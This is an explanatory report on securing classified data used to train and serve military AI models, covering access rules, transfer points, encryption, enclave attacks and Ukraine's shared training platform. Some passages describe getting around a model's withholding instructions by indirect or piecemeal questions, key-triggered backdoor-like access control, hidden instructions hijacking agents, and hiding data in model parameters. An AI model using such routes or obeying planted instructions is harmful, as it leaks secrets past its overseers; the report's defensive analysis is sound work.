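|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from the satellite images | Everyone cleared to use the model | Users on the Secret network | Analysts connected to the Secret store |
| What a crashed drone exposes | A Secret model | The unclassified model | The unclassified model |
| Main continuing cost | Clearances and protected equipment for all users | Testing and updating two models | Running the store and its access rules |
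| If the agency withdraws an image | Retrain the only model | Retrain the Secret copy | Delete the image and its embedding |

Two models seem best for the recogniser, because the skill of recognising a vehicle has to be in the parameters. Retrieval suits a planning assistant better, since most of its users want facts that change, such as where a ship is today. German describes an analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system retrieves only from classified reports that the analyst has clearance to use, and the commercial language model that writes the answer runs on secure servers. Such systems are often set to delete the questions and answers when the session ends.

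That arrangement also preserves need to know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the AI infrastructure company Unstructured, told German that if every assistant held all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst working on Iraq could then ask for the names of informants in Asia. With separate libraries, the analyst's assistant has nothing to retrieve about them, provided the access rules work. Raymond's company prepares files for such libraries, and most of the other people German quotes have also sold related products, so they have a commercial reason to favour retrieval. The reasoning is still sound, because it is much easier to withhold a document than to stop a model from revealing something it has learned.

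Retrieval can keep secrets out of a model's parameters, but logs of questions, retrieved passages and answers are useful for improving the model, and training on them puts the secrets into the parameters. In June 2026 Palantir announced an engine for adapting Nvidia's open models in classified environments. Edwards (2026) reports in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* that the engine collects user telemetry and traces, which are records of how people and the system worked, to train models further. Palantir promises explicit authorisation for data use, separation between customers and a right to erasure. An agency considering the engine should ask whether erasure includes retraining any model that has learned from the traces.

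### Making sensitive data less sensitive

A force can also try to remove the secret before training. The NSA and its partners recommend masking where possible, which means replacing sensitive values with false but realistic ones that keep the same overall distribution. For the drone images, engineers could replace exact positions and times. The recogniser doesn't need either to identify a vehicle, so masking them would have almost no effect on its performance.

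Masking the satellite images is harder because the secret information is in the pixels. Engineers could reduce the resolution until the images reveal nothing about the satellite, but that would also remove the detail that made them valuable. A recognisable ridge may still reveal the location after someone has changed the coordinates.

Compilation can also occur within a single document, when several harmless details together identify a person whose name has been removed. Suppose a report gives an informant's rank, home region and recent posting, each shared by one in ten of an army's 1,000 officers. If the details are independent, only one officer on average fits all three (1,000 × 0.1³). An official with the authority to lower the marking should therefore review the masked version, preferably after someone has tried to undo the masking.

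The classification of synthetic data also depends on its sources. A 3D model built from public parade photographs can produce unclassified pictures of the vehicle. If the designers took its measurements from the Secret satellite images, the pictures are derivative material and are initially classified Secret. A generator trained on the satellite images is no easier to clear, since it may reproduce some of them closely. Synthetic data therefore saves the most work when it can be made without classified information.

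Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

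A small ε means that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, which designers usually set well below one divided by the number of records.

The definition limits how well membership inference can work. If an attacker wrongly flags a fraction F of non-members as members, the fraction of true members the attacker catches cannot exceed e^ε·F + δ. The table shows this limit when F is one in 1,000 and δ is small enough to ignore.

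| ε | e^ε | Most true members an attacker can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Practically all |

A model with ε = 8 may still be hard to attack, because an attack may be much less successful than these limits allow, but the guarantee is too weak to show whether it is.

The usual way to train such a model changes each step of the learning procedure. The program computes the gradient gᵢ for each image in a batch, which is the direction in which that image's loss rises fastest. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds random noise to the sum, and then updates the parameters:

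θ ← θ − (η/B) [Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise]

Here B is the number of images in the batch, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction. More noise gives a smaller ε, and each step uses up some of the privacy budget.

Accuracy falls most for rare objects. A batch of 1,024 images contains about ten air-defence vehicles, which together can move the parameters by at most 10C before averaging, against noise of about C if σ is 1. A new variant that accounts for one image in 10,000 appears in only one batch in ten, so its average contribution is at most 0.1C a batch, a tenth of the noise. Training for more steps averages out some of the noise but uses more of the privacy budget. The NSA and its partners acknowledge this trade-off between accuracy and protection from membership inference, and warn that the computation required may also limit the use of privacy techniques.

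A second difficulty, more important for classified data, is that differential privacy's guarantee protects one record, while a military secret may be spread over many. Leaving δ aside, ε grows to kε for a group of k records. If 50 satellite images show the same hidden base, training with ε = 1 gives the base a guarantee of only ε = 50, which is worthless. All 5,000 images reveal the satellite's resolution. The force would have to treat everything that shares a secret as one record, and the noise needed to protect that record would probably keep the model from learning much from the images. Differential privacy is a sensible extra protection for a model that stays Secret, but a weak reason to declassify one.

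Federated learning, which allies sometimes hope will avoid the problem, still requires classification decisions. Each ally trains on its own data and shares only updates to the model, but those updates can reveal parts of the data, so an update computed on Secret images should initially be classified Secret. The NSA and its partners recommend adding secure multi-party computation, which lets the participants combine their values without showing them to one another. The combined model still needs a classification.

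### The Pentagon's plans to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises a US defence official's account of the arrangements. A copy of a company's model would go to an accredited data centre for training. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

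According to The Decoder, this would be the first time sensitive intelligence became part of AI models themselves. This is probably true only of the large language models of companies such as OpenAI and xAI, since the same article mentions earlier contracts for computer-vision models.

The argument for training models on classified records is that retrieval gives a model facts but little experience. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, a model trained on these records might give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public. An analyst who has read ten thousand battlefield assessments notices things that a newcomer with a search engine misses, and the hope is that training would have a similar effect.

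Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, said the main risk is that staff could receive information above their clearance if the whole department used one model. This could cause harm even if the secrets never became public. Separate models for separate groups would reduce that risk but multiply the cost. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told German that the choice is "kind of a Catch-22" because a model given enough information to do its job would also contain too much.

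Since March, companies have moved further into classified networks, but the public announcements do not confirm the plan. On 1 May the Pentagon said it had made agreements with seven companies, and it added an eighth later that day. The agreements cover networks for Secret data and the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). They concern deployment, in which a model can answer questions about classified documents without being trained on them. In a June memo, the president told the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

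The closest public example came on 1 December in Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), in which the company says it fine-tuned a small open model for intelligence writing with a Department of War customer. It claims the model beats workflows based on the most advanced models at less than 1% of the cost, and runs on devices that officers can use in the field without communications. Scale AI does not state the classification of the training data. If the data was Secret, each device presents the same difficulty as a drone carrying the Secret recogniser.

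The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows another drawback of putting secrets into parameters. After Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models on classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said relying on one model had been a mistake and that he wanted several because the leading supplier changes so often.

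The case for retrieving classified documents, rather than training a model on them, is stronger when the Pentagon uses several suppliers and changes models often. A document library can stay in place when the model changes. What a model learns in training is harder to transfer, so the Pentagon would have to train each replacement again and protect or destroy every old copy. Owning the data also does not settle who owns the trained parameters, so a contract should specify this before training starts.

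### Letting software choose the level

All of this depends on people marking data correctly, and the Pentagon thinks they often don't. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided Air Force tools. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), a small deployment is due within six months. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions.

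That phrase could mean a reference that only stores the decisions officials make, so that everyone works from current guides. It could also mean software that makes the decisions, or proposes them so quickly that officials approve them without much thought. The first would be a modest reform, but the second would hand over a responsibility that the department has reserved for designated people. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

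There is a strong case for changing the manual classification process. An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of officials with original classification authority working with old software, and attributed outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification to the manual process. It also described a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, which would take roughly 1,170 person-years to review at one minute a page. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that over-classification can keep information from coalition partners who need it. For the recogniser's owner, it could mean that the ally never receives a model it is entitled to use, or that useful images stay on a network that isn't used for training.

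Speed also increases the number of mistakes. If software marked 0.1% of the backlog too low, it would expose 140,000 pages. Human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, but a program may repeat the same error on every page of a certain kind. Tools trained on past decisions would learn the over-classification that the Air Force complains about. Wallin also worried that an adversary might obtain wrongly released information through an ally with weaker security.

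A program could refer doubtful cases to a person. Let p be its estimate that a page is sensitive, L the harm of releasing a sensitive page and W the harm of withholding a harmless one. Release does less expected harm only if pL < (1 − p)W, which means

p < W / (L + W)

If a leak is 99 times as harmful as needless secrecy, the program should release a page without review only when the estimated probability that it is sensitive is below 1%. This works only if the estimates are accurate, so that about one in a hundred pages given a 1% probability really is sensitive. Wallin believes most information is not sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much. If so, a cautious threshold could still clear much of the backlog.

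Compilation is harder to automate. Wallin warned of an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary pieces together a secret from separately declassified items, and faster release would give the adversary more items to combine. A program cannot detect this by judging each page alone, however accurately. It would have to compare each page with everything already released, including data from other agencies and the open web. ACME's register would also be a compilation, because an enemy could use a complete list of what the department considers secret, with reasons, to decide where to look.

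Wallin also questioned the pilot's short length. Six months may be enough to compare the software's markings with those of experienced officials on the same pages, counting errors in each direction separately. But a pilot that short is unlikely to reveal whether an adversary has combined released pages to work out something that should have stayed secret.

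## Enforcing access with permissions and encryption

Once the force's images and documents are labelled, software has to refuse requests that break the rules. Many military systems still follow two sets of rules from the 1970s, one for secrecy and one for integrity. For AI systems, one set often allows a request that the other forbids.

### No reading up, no writing down

The secrecy rules come from an attempt to let people with different clearances share one computer safely. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described such a computer mathematically and gave precise meanings to "security" and "compromise". The model that grew out of their work has two rules:

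- A program may read an item only if the program's label is at least as high as the item's (no reading up).
- A program may write to an item only if the item's label is at least as high as the program's (no writing down).

A label consists of a classification level ℓ and a set of programmes P. Label 1 is at least as high as label 2 if ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ and P₁ contains every programme in P₂. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who doesn't belong to a hypothetical HERON programme therefore cannot read a Secret HERON image.

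The second rule stops programs from leaking files that their users are allowed to read. Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance installs a free image viewer that contains hidden code. Under the first rule alone, the code could read every Secret file the engineer can read and copy it to an unclassified folder. The second rule blocks the copy, whatever the engineer intended. It also means that a training program that has read the Secret satellite images can save its model only to storage marked Secret or higher.

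Applied strictly, these rules keep raising the classification of data. If a planning assistant reads one Secret report, everything it writes for the rest of the session is Secret, including a fuel order that would otherwise have been unclassified. Only an authorised person or a specially trusted program can lower the order's classification, and the rules do not explain how to make such a program trustworthy.

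Kenneth Biba turned the rules upside down in the mid-1970s to protect integrity. Each item has an integrity grade that shows how far people can rely on it. A program may not read data with a lower grade than its own (no reading down) or write to data with a higher one (no writing up). If s is secrecy and t is integrity, a model trained on items xᵢ gets

s(model) = max s(xᵢ), t(model) = min t(xᵢ)

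The web collector's pictures are graded F, so under a strict reading a single one would lower the recogniser's grade to F, and high-integrity targeting software could not use the recogniser's output.

| Flow | Secrecy rules | Integrity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open-web images into a Secret training network | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A soldier's unchecked correction into the Secret dataset | Allowed | Forbidden |
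| A verified Secret report into an unclassified chatbot | Forbidden | Allowed |

Ray (2018), in lecture slides from Colorado State University, explains that using one label for both secrecy and integrity prevents any flow between classes, because secrecy lets information move only upwards and integrity only downwards. Ray's solution is to give each item two independent labels. Karger, Austel and Toll (2000) at IBM proposed a single policy in *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity*, which they said solved many of the perceived drawbacks of Biba's model.

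Separate labels make the rules usable, but the rules still bar a high-integrity training network from reading web data until someone raises the data's integrity grade. The quarantine procedure described earlier does this. In Biba's terms, quarantine is an exception to the rules, and its reliability depends on its checks. An authorised reviewer who passes a photograph of a decoy raises the integrity grade of false data.

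### Transfer points between networks

Armed forces usually run separate networks for each classification level and connect them at a few guarded points. Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists typical parts of such a point, including content filters, isolated chambers for opening suspicious files, audit logs and data diodes, which let data flow one way only. The transfer point should block everything by default and pass only data that matches predefined rules. For the web collector's images, the route into a Secret network might have four steps:

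1. A machine on the unclassified side checks the supplier's hashes and rejects any file that isn't in an approved format.
2. A converter decodes each picture into plain pixels and writes a new file, which discards most code hidden in the original.
3. A diode carries the new file across. It is often a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, with no means of sending light back.
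4. An isolated machine on the Secret side scans the file, records its new hash beside the old one and places it in quarantine.

The converter removes malicious software but keeps a false picture intact, so a poisoned image will usually survive the trip.

A diode also prevents the receiver from reporting that a file failed to arrive. At one megabyte each, the 98,576 images take about 13 minutes to cross a one-gigabit-per-second link. If one file in 10,000 is lost at random, about ten will be missing. Sending everything twice reduces the expected loss to about 0.001 files, and a list of hashes sent with the images shows whether any are still missing.

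According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ*, US rules now require hardware-enforced one-way transfer for all data to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet. Owl sells diodes, which enforce one-way transfer, so it has an interest in the rule. Two-way links are also possible. The security manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), describes designs in which authorisations control access to data at several classifications.

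Exports are harder to police than imports. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people can hide data inside other data in effectively unlimited ways, so a transfer point handling complex files can only reduce the amount that leaks. Searching for forbidden words will not stop a deliberate thief. An insider could change the lowest bit of every pixel in a 640 × 640 picture to hide 51,200 bytes, enough for a report of about 8,000 words, and the picture would look the same. A trained model with 100 million parameters and four unimportant bits in each could carry 50 megabytes.

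Exports are therefore safest when they carry little information. If the Secret recogniser sends out only one of 64 vehicle codes for each picture, each answer can carry at most six bits. An insider could still encode a message in the choice of codes, but would need more than 68,000 answers to send the same report. Rounding a model's parameters before export similarly removes the hidden bits, but it doesn't remove secrets the model has learned.

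The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) revised its advice in May 2026. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) argues against treating a transfer point as a single appliance that sits between two networks and eliminates risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the centre now describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and that it is retiring its older import and export designs. The Australian guidance had already warned against relying on the equipment alone, so the two agencies agree more than their different terms suggest. The pipeline is the more useful idea for an AI owner, because the most important checks, such as looking at the air-defence images, happen well away from the diode.

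### One question to the planning assistant

The older practice was to trust anyone already inside a network. Zero trust replaces this with a check on every request, wherever it comes from. The NSA and its partners recommend it for AI data, but buying zero-trust products does not guarantee that every request is checked. Digital Watch's *UK cyber guidance targets legacy trust in network access* reports the British centre's warning that many deployments still treat a user's network location as a main sign of trust.

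Attribute-based access control determines who gets access. The alternative is to assign people roles, such as "Secret analyst, HERON", but the number of roles soon becomes unmanageable. Three clearance levels, four nationalities and any combination of ten programmes would require 12,288 roles (3 × 4 × 2¹⁰). A policy based on attributes can state the same restrictions in a few lines.

Suppose a captain asks the planning assistant which bridges on a northern route can take loaded fuel lorries. The document store holds 9,400 documents.

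| Step | What the system checks | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The captain's smart card signs a random challenge with its private key, after a PIN | Captain 512 |
| Clearance | The personnel office's current record | Secret, not a member of HERON |
| Need to know | The operations staff's list of tasks | Route planning, northern sector, until 30 June |
| Device | The laptop's certificate and software updates | Managed by the force and up to date |
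| Data label | The signed label on each document | 188 documents fit the captain's attributes |
| Decision | The written policy, applied to all of the above | Search those 188 and no others |
| Log | Who asked, what the system released, under which version of the policy | One signed entry |

For a user u and a document d, the central test is

permit(u, d) = clearance(u) ≥ level(d) AND programmes(d) ⊆ programmes(u) AND nationality(u) ∈ release(d) AND task(u) covers subject(d) AND device(u) is approved

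If any part of the test fails, the system denies access. It repeats the test at the next question, so the captain loses access if the laptop misses a security update or the task ends.

Need to know is the weakest term in the formula. Software can compare clearances exactly, but need to know depends on a list of tasks that somebody has to maintain, and people are quicker to ask for access than to give it up. If 2% of task records for 5,000 staff are out of date, 100 people may still be able to read material for jobs they have left. If every task has an expiry date, access ends unless someone renews it, and staff who still need it will report the refusal.

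Defence organisations need to decide in advance what happens when the system that checks permissions fails. Refusing everyone when the clearance database goes down protects secrets but could leave a unit under attack without its maps. One compromise is an emergency override that opens a limited set of documents, alerts a supervisor at once and expires within hours. A drone or forward headquarters without a connection has to use stored permissions, which, like stored revocation lists, can be out of date.

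The log is also sensitive, because Captain 512's questions reveal which route the force is considering. It needs a label at least as high as the highest label on any question or answer in it.

### Filtering before the model reads anything

The search has to apply these permissions before any text reaches the language model. If D is the whole store and q the question, the system first forms the permitted set and only then looks for the k most relevant documents:

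D(u) = {d ∈ D : permit(u, d)}, answer = model(q, top-k of D(u))

Some designs search the whole store and remove forbidden documents afterwards, which works badly even when nothing leaks. The captain may read 2% of the store, so if relevance is unrelated to permission, an average of only 0.2 of the ten best matches will remain, and the assistant will usually have no documents to answer from. Checking the model's finished answer is worse, since the model may already have paraphrased a forbidden report or left a bridge off the list because a secret document mentioned that engineers had mined it.

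The force can test filtering first, because if two stores differ only in documents the captain may not read, the captain should be as likely to get any given answer from one as from the other. Testers can add an invented report about a bridge to the HERON files, repeat the captain's question with the model's randomness fixed, and check whether the answer changes.

Several ordinary features would fail the test. Many search programs rank documents partly by how rare a word is across the whole store, so adding secret documents changes the order of the permitted ones. A message such as "three results hidden" reveals that hidden documents exist. A cache that reuses answers may give the captain one prepared for a HERON analyst. Programs also split long documents into passages before indexing them, and each passage must keep its document's label.

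Permission checks don't solve the compilation problem described earlier. An assistant makes the problem worse because it can combine all 188 documents in seconds. Daily limits on how much each user can retrieve will slow a thief, but they will also frustrate planners with legitimate needs.

### Models that keep secrets from some of their users

Filtering cannot protect information that a model learned in training. If a force trains one model on everything and instructs it to withhold HERON material from outsiders, the secret remains in the parameters. The instruction is only more text that competes with the user's text, so a user may get around it by asking indirectly, in another language, or for one small fact at a time.

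Even a very high refusal rate isn't enough to prevent leaks. If a model refuses correctly 99.9% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In an opinion article, *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody reports that more than 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service. If each made one attempt against a model that failed once in 100,000, about 17 would succeed. The two tools the Pentagon added in August may handle only controlled unclassified information, which limits the damage. Cody argues that convenience will erode users' discipline, and although he offers no evidence of a leak from the service, the number of users is still a risk.

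Separate models for separate groups, as discussed earlier, give the strongest protection but cost the most. Adapters are cheaper. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a shared base model whose own parameters stay fixed. For a square block of parameters W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

where B has few columns and A has few rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million parameters. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The force trains the base on material that every user may see and one adapter on each group's documents. When the captain signs in, the system loads only the adapters that the captain's attributes permit, so the HERON parameters take no part in the answer.

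Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested this arrangement in 2024 under the name AdapterSwap. They reported that it let them add new data efficiently, control access to each group's knowledge, and delete a batch of data by removing its adapter. It is harder to use in the military because people often belong to several programmes. Combining separately trained adapters can make the answers worse, while training one for every combination of ten programmes would take 1,024 adapters. Access to each adapter must also be limited to people with the right clearance, because it contains information learned from the group's documents.

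Other researchers have tried to teach one model to recognise permissions. SudoLM, also from 2024, trains a model to use its restricted knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret key. In its developers' tests in two settings, it blocked users without the key and largely kept the model's general ability. It works much like a backdoor, with the key as the trigger. All the knowledge is still in the parameters, so somebody who steals the key or the model file gets past the control. Blocking a set of test questions also does not prove that no other question could extract the knowledge without the key.

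Adapters could reasonably separate programmes at the same classification level, as long as ordinary access control decides which adapters to load. A learned key is too weak even for that, though it might stop accidental disclosure among people who could all see the material anyway. The force still needs separate models on separate networks for a boundary between Secret and unclassified.

### AI agents as users

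An AI agent is a program that uses a model to take actions, such as searching files, filling in an order or running code, as well as to answer questions. It often runs under the account of the person who started it. A colonel's agent can then do everything the colonel's account permits, at any hour and much faster than the colonel could, and the log shows only the colonel's name.

The better practice is to treat the agent as a user in its own right, with its own identity and credentials. For each task, its rights should be those that everyone concerned holds in common:

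rights = R(agent) ∩ R(person) ∩ R(task)

A supply agent working for the colonel might be allowed to read fuel stocks and draft an order, but not to send the order or open personnel files, even though the colonel can do both. The agent's credentials should expire when the task ends. If it starts a second agent to help, the second must not receive more rights than the first.

The access system must check each action from outside the model, because a false document may contain instructions that change the agent's behaviour (a later section covers this). Under Bell and LaPadula's second rule, once an agent has read a Secret report, the system should withdraw its connection to unclassified email and the web until someone closes the session and erases its memory. The agent then cannot send the secret out, even if a hidden instruction tells it to. The rule is inconvenient for tasks that need both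 kinds of source, so the agent should collect the web material first.

### People with permission to do harm

The Australian Signals Directorate counts careless users and administrators who misconfigure equipment as insider threats, along with people who act deliberately or are deceived. The most useful protection against all of them is to give each person only the access their work needs, and to grant read and write access separately.

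| Who | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Assigned images, with positions removed | Vehicle labels for those images |
| Training program | One signed version of the dataset | A new model file |
| Storage administrator | Encrypted files, without the keys | Copies and backups |
| Data owner | The whole dataset | A new manifest, if a second person also signs |

An intruder who takes over the training program in this table cannot use it to poison the data, and the administrator cannot read the pictures while moving them. The administrator could still delete them, so someone else should control one set of backups.

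A second person should approve changes to both confidentiality labels and vehicle labels. A false "Unclassified" label would send a Secret image to the wrong network, and a false "lorry" label would train the recogniser on an error. Reviewing all 1,048,576 vehicle labels again at ten seconds each would take about 2,900 hours, but reviewing only proposed changes to or from "air-defence vehicle" would take a small fraction of that. The reviewer should choose a label before seeing the proposed one. Software should pick the reviewer at random, because two friends who always approve each other's work provide no independent check.

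The Jack Teixeira case shows the risk of treating a clearance as sufficient for access. Teixeira held a Top Secret clearance because he maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His job did not require him to read intelligence reports, but the system let him open them. In 2022 and 2023 he posted classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to a group on the chat service Discord. Air Force inspectors later found that supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence without a need to know and had not properly reported it. In November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

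An access policy that compared each report with the reader's task would have refused most of those requests and recorded the refusals, which might have been harder to overlook than a colleague's odd behaviour. But an analyst with a genuine reason to read the same reports could still have photographed the screen. An AI assistant increases the risk from both kinds of insider, because it can summarise hundreds of reports in answer to one question, so a thief no longer has to find and read them.

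### Encryption and its keys

Access rules apply only while the software that enforces them controls how the data is read. A thief who removes a disk from the data centre can read it on another machine unless the force has encrypted it. The NSA and its partners call AES-256 the de facto industry standard for encrypting stored data.

AES-256 scrambles and restores data with the same 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A large quantum computer could search them more efficiently but would still need around 2¹²⁸ steps, so the agencies consider AES-256 resistant to that threat. For data in transit they suggest TLS, the protocol that protects websites, with AES-256 "or" post-quantum encryption. The "or" could mislead, because the two ends of a TLS connection must first agree on a key, usually with elliptic curves, and an enemy who records the connection today could recover that key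 once it has a quantum computer. Drone video that will still be sensitive in ten years needs a quantum-resistant key exchange as well as AES-256.

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. In a common method called counter mode, the sender combines the data P with a stream of bits S generated from the key:

C = P ⊕ S

With some encryption methods, if an intruder flips one bit of the encrypted data, the same bit flips in the decrypted data. An intruder who knows where a file stores its vehicle code could therefore change that code without knowing the key or reading anything else. Whole-disk encryption usually can't detect such changes either, although its different design makes their effects harder for the intruder to control.

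An authenticated mode such as AES-GCM adds a tag that the receiver checks before using the data:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, P, A)

K is the key, N is a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key, and T is the tag. A is extra information, such as the image number and its confidentiality label, that stays readable but nobody can change undetected. If an intruder attaches the encrypted image to a different label, decryption fails. As with the keyed hashes described earlier, anyone who holds K can forge data, so the dataset still needs a digital signature.

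Reusing N can reveal the relationship between two messages and let an attacker forge tags. Software that picks N at random should change keys after about 4.3 billion messages (2³²). The recogniser's whole dataset could be encrypted 4,096 times before reaching that limit. Forty drones that share one key and each encrypt 30 video frames a second would reach it in 41 days, which is another reason to give each drone its own key.

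#### Keys that protect other keys

A force with a million images usually organises its encryption keys in a hierarchy. A separate data key encrypts each image, a group key encrypts the data keys for one supplier or programme, and a master key inside a hardware security module encrypts the group keys. To replace a group key, the force re-encrypts at most 34 megabytes of data keys instead of a terabyte of images. But if a thief has already copied the data keys, the force has to re-encrypt the images.

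The hierarchy can also enforce need to know. If the key service releases the HERON key only after the access check described above, an administrator who bypasses the file permissions gets unreadable data.

The NSA and its partners recommend storage devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, a US standard for the hardware and software that perform encryption. Validation gives evidence that a module carries out its algorithms correctly and protects its keys to a stated level. It doesn't cover how the buyer uses the module, so a validated device is still compliant even if its users expose the password.

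Destroying a key is also a quick way to delete data. The agencies list this "cryptographic erase" as a way to clear drives before reuse, along with block erasure and overwriting. If the ally withdraws all 250,000 of its pictures, the force can destroy the ally's group key and make every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. This works only if no one kept another copy of that key, the data keys or the unencrypted pictures. The force also has to plan for this in advance, because if one key protected the whole dataset, destroying it would delete everyone else's data too.

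### Secure enclaves and attacks on them

Ordinary programs must decrypt data before they can use it, which exposes it to whoever controls the machine. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and hidden from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and its administrators. Newer versions can protect a whole virtual machine, and some graphics processors for AI offer a similar mode.

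The data owner needs proof that the enclave is genuine before sending anything. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the code loaded into the enclave and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The owner compares the hash with that of the approved training program and checks the signature. The key service releases the data key only after both checks pass, over a connection that ends inside the enclave.

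Academic teams weakened confidence in this arrangement in the autumn of 2025, a few months after the joint guidance recommended enclaves. In the Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, they put a small device between the processor and its memory chips, using equipment that cost about $50 to $1,000. They exploited the fact that Intel and AMD processors encrypted the same data at the same address to the same value each time. In some of the attacks, they obtained the keys used for attestation. This is more serious than reading one enclave's memory, because a thief with such a key can imitate a genuine enclave and ask the owner to send the data.

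The manufacturers replied that they do not claim their designs resist someone with physical access to the machine. In January 2026 another team published an attack on AMD's protected virtual machines that needed only control of the host's software, and AMD issued fixes. An owner should therefore check that an attestation shows current updates as well as the right code.

The risk of a physical attack on an enclave depends on where the machine is. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced a plan to run CoreWeave's AI platform inside accredited facilities for classified work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Guards and inspections at such a site make it difficult to fit a device to a server, and the enclave gives extra protection against a dishonest administrator. In an ordinary rented data centre,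 the enclave may be the main barrier between the operator's staff and the data. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone has unlimited physical access to it, so the owner should assume that its enclave will eventually fail.

Encryption has limits that better hardware will not remove. It does not stop authorised users from misusing data they can read, and it does not detect false labels. A model may reveal part of its training data in an answer even if all its files are encrypted. An enemy who cannot read a drone's video may still detect when the drone starts transmitting and how much data it sends. An intruder who cannot decrypt the force's images can still delete them or encrypt them again with a different key.

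### Ukraine's shared training data

Ukraine has combined many of these controls to let other countries learn from its battlefield data without taking the data away. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported the defence minister's announcement on 12 March. A cabinet resolution provides for companies and partner countries to train models on a platform that gives no direct access to sensitive databases, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* data announcement.

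The platform, Avengers Labs, holds five million labelled frames, almost five times as many images as the invented recogniser's training set. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* says that a detection system trained on the data finds 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. A company that wants access must sign a licence. Its owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the company must not be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. These checks resemble the "know your supplier" review described earlier, applied to a customer. The ministry's listed criteria concern the company and its leadership, so other controls must address the risk from an ordinary employee.

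Britain, the first foreign partner, signed an agreement on 24 August, according to the UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A month later, Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect personnel who are still fighting. It had shared combat data with allies before, but not access to the training system itself. Denmark signed a letter of intent in November that includes access to the platform, according to Singsit (2026) in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*.

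Because Ukraine keeps the data in one place instead of handing out copies, it can end a company's access, correct a wrong label for everyone at once, and log what each user does. The delay in sharing data makes positions less useful to Russia, since a gun photographed a month ago has probably moved. It protects facts that change slowly less well, such as how much detail a camera can resolve or which camouflage defeats the detector. A list of the 30% of targets that the system misses would be more valuable to Russia than most of the pictures.

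Trained models are the obvious gap in these controls, because a British company needs to take its model away to put it in a drone, and the model retains some information from its training data. A dishonest engineer could also hide pictures in its parameters, as described above. The ministry's announcements do not explain what checks a finished model must pass before export, though the detailed terms are in Cabinet Resolution No. 310. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine mentions secure data and computing pathways and joint assurance, but does not describe them in detail. Sensible checks would include running only training code that Ukraine's staff have inspected, limiting the size of the exported file, rounding the model's parameters and testing the model for memorised images.

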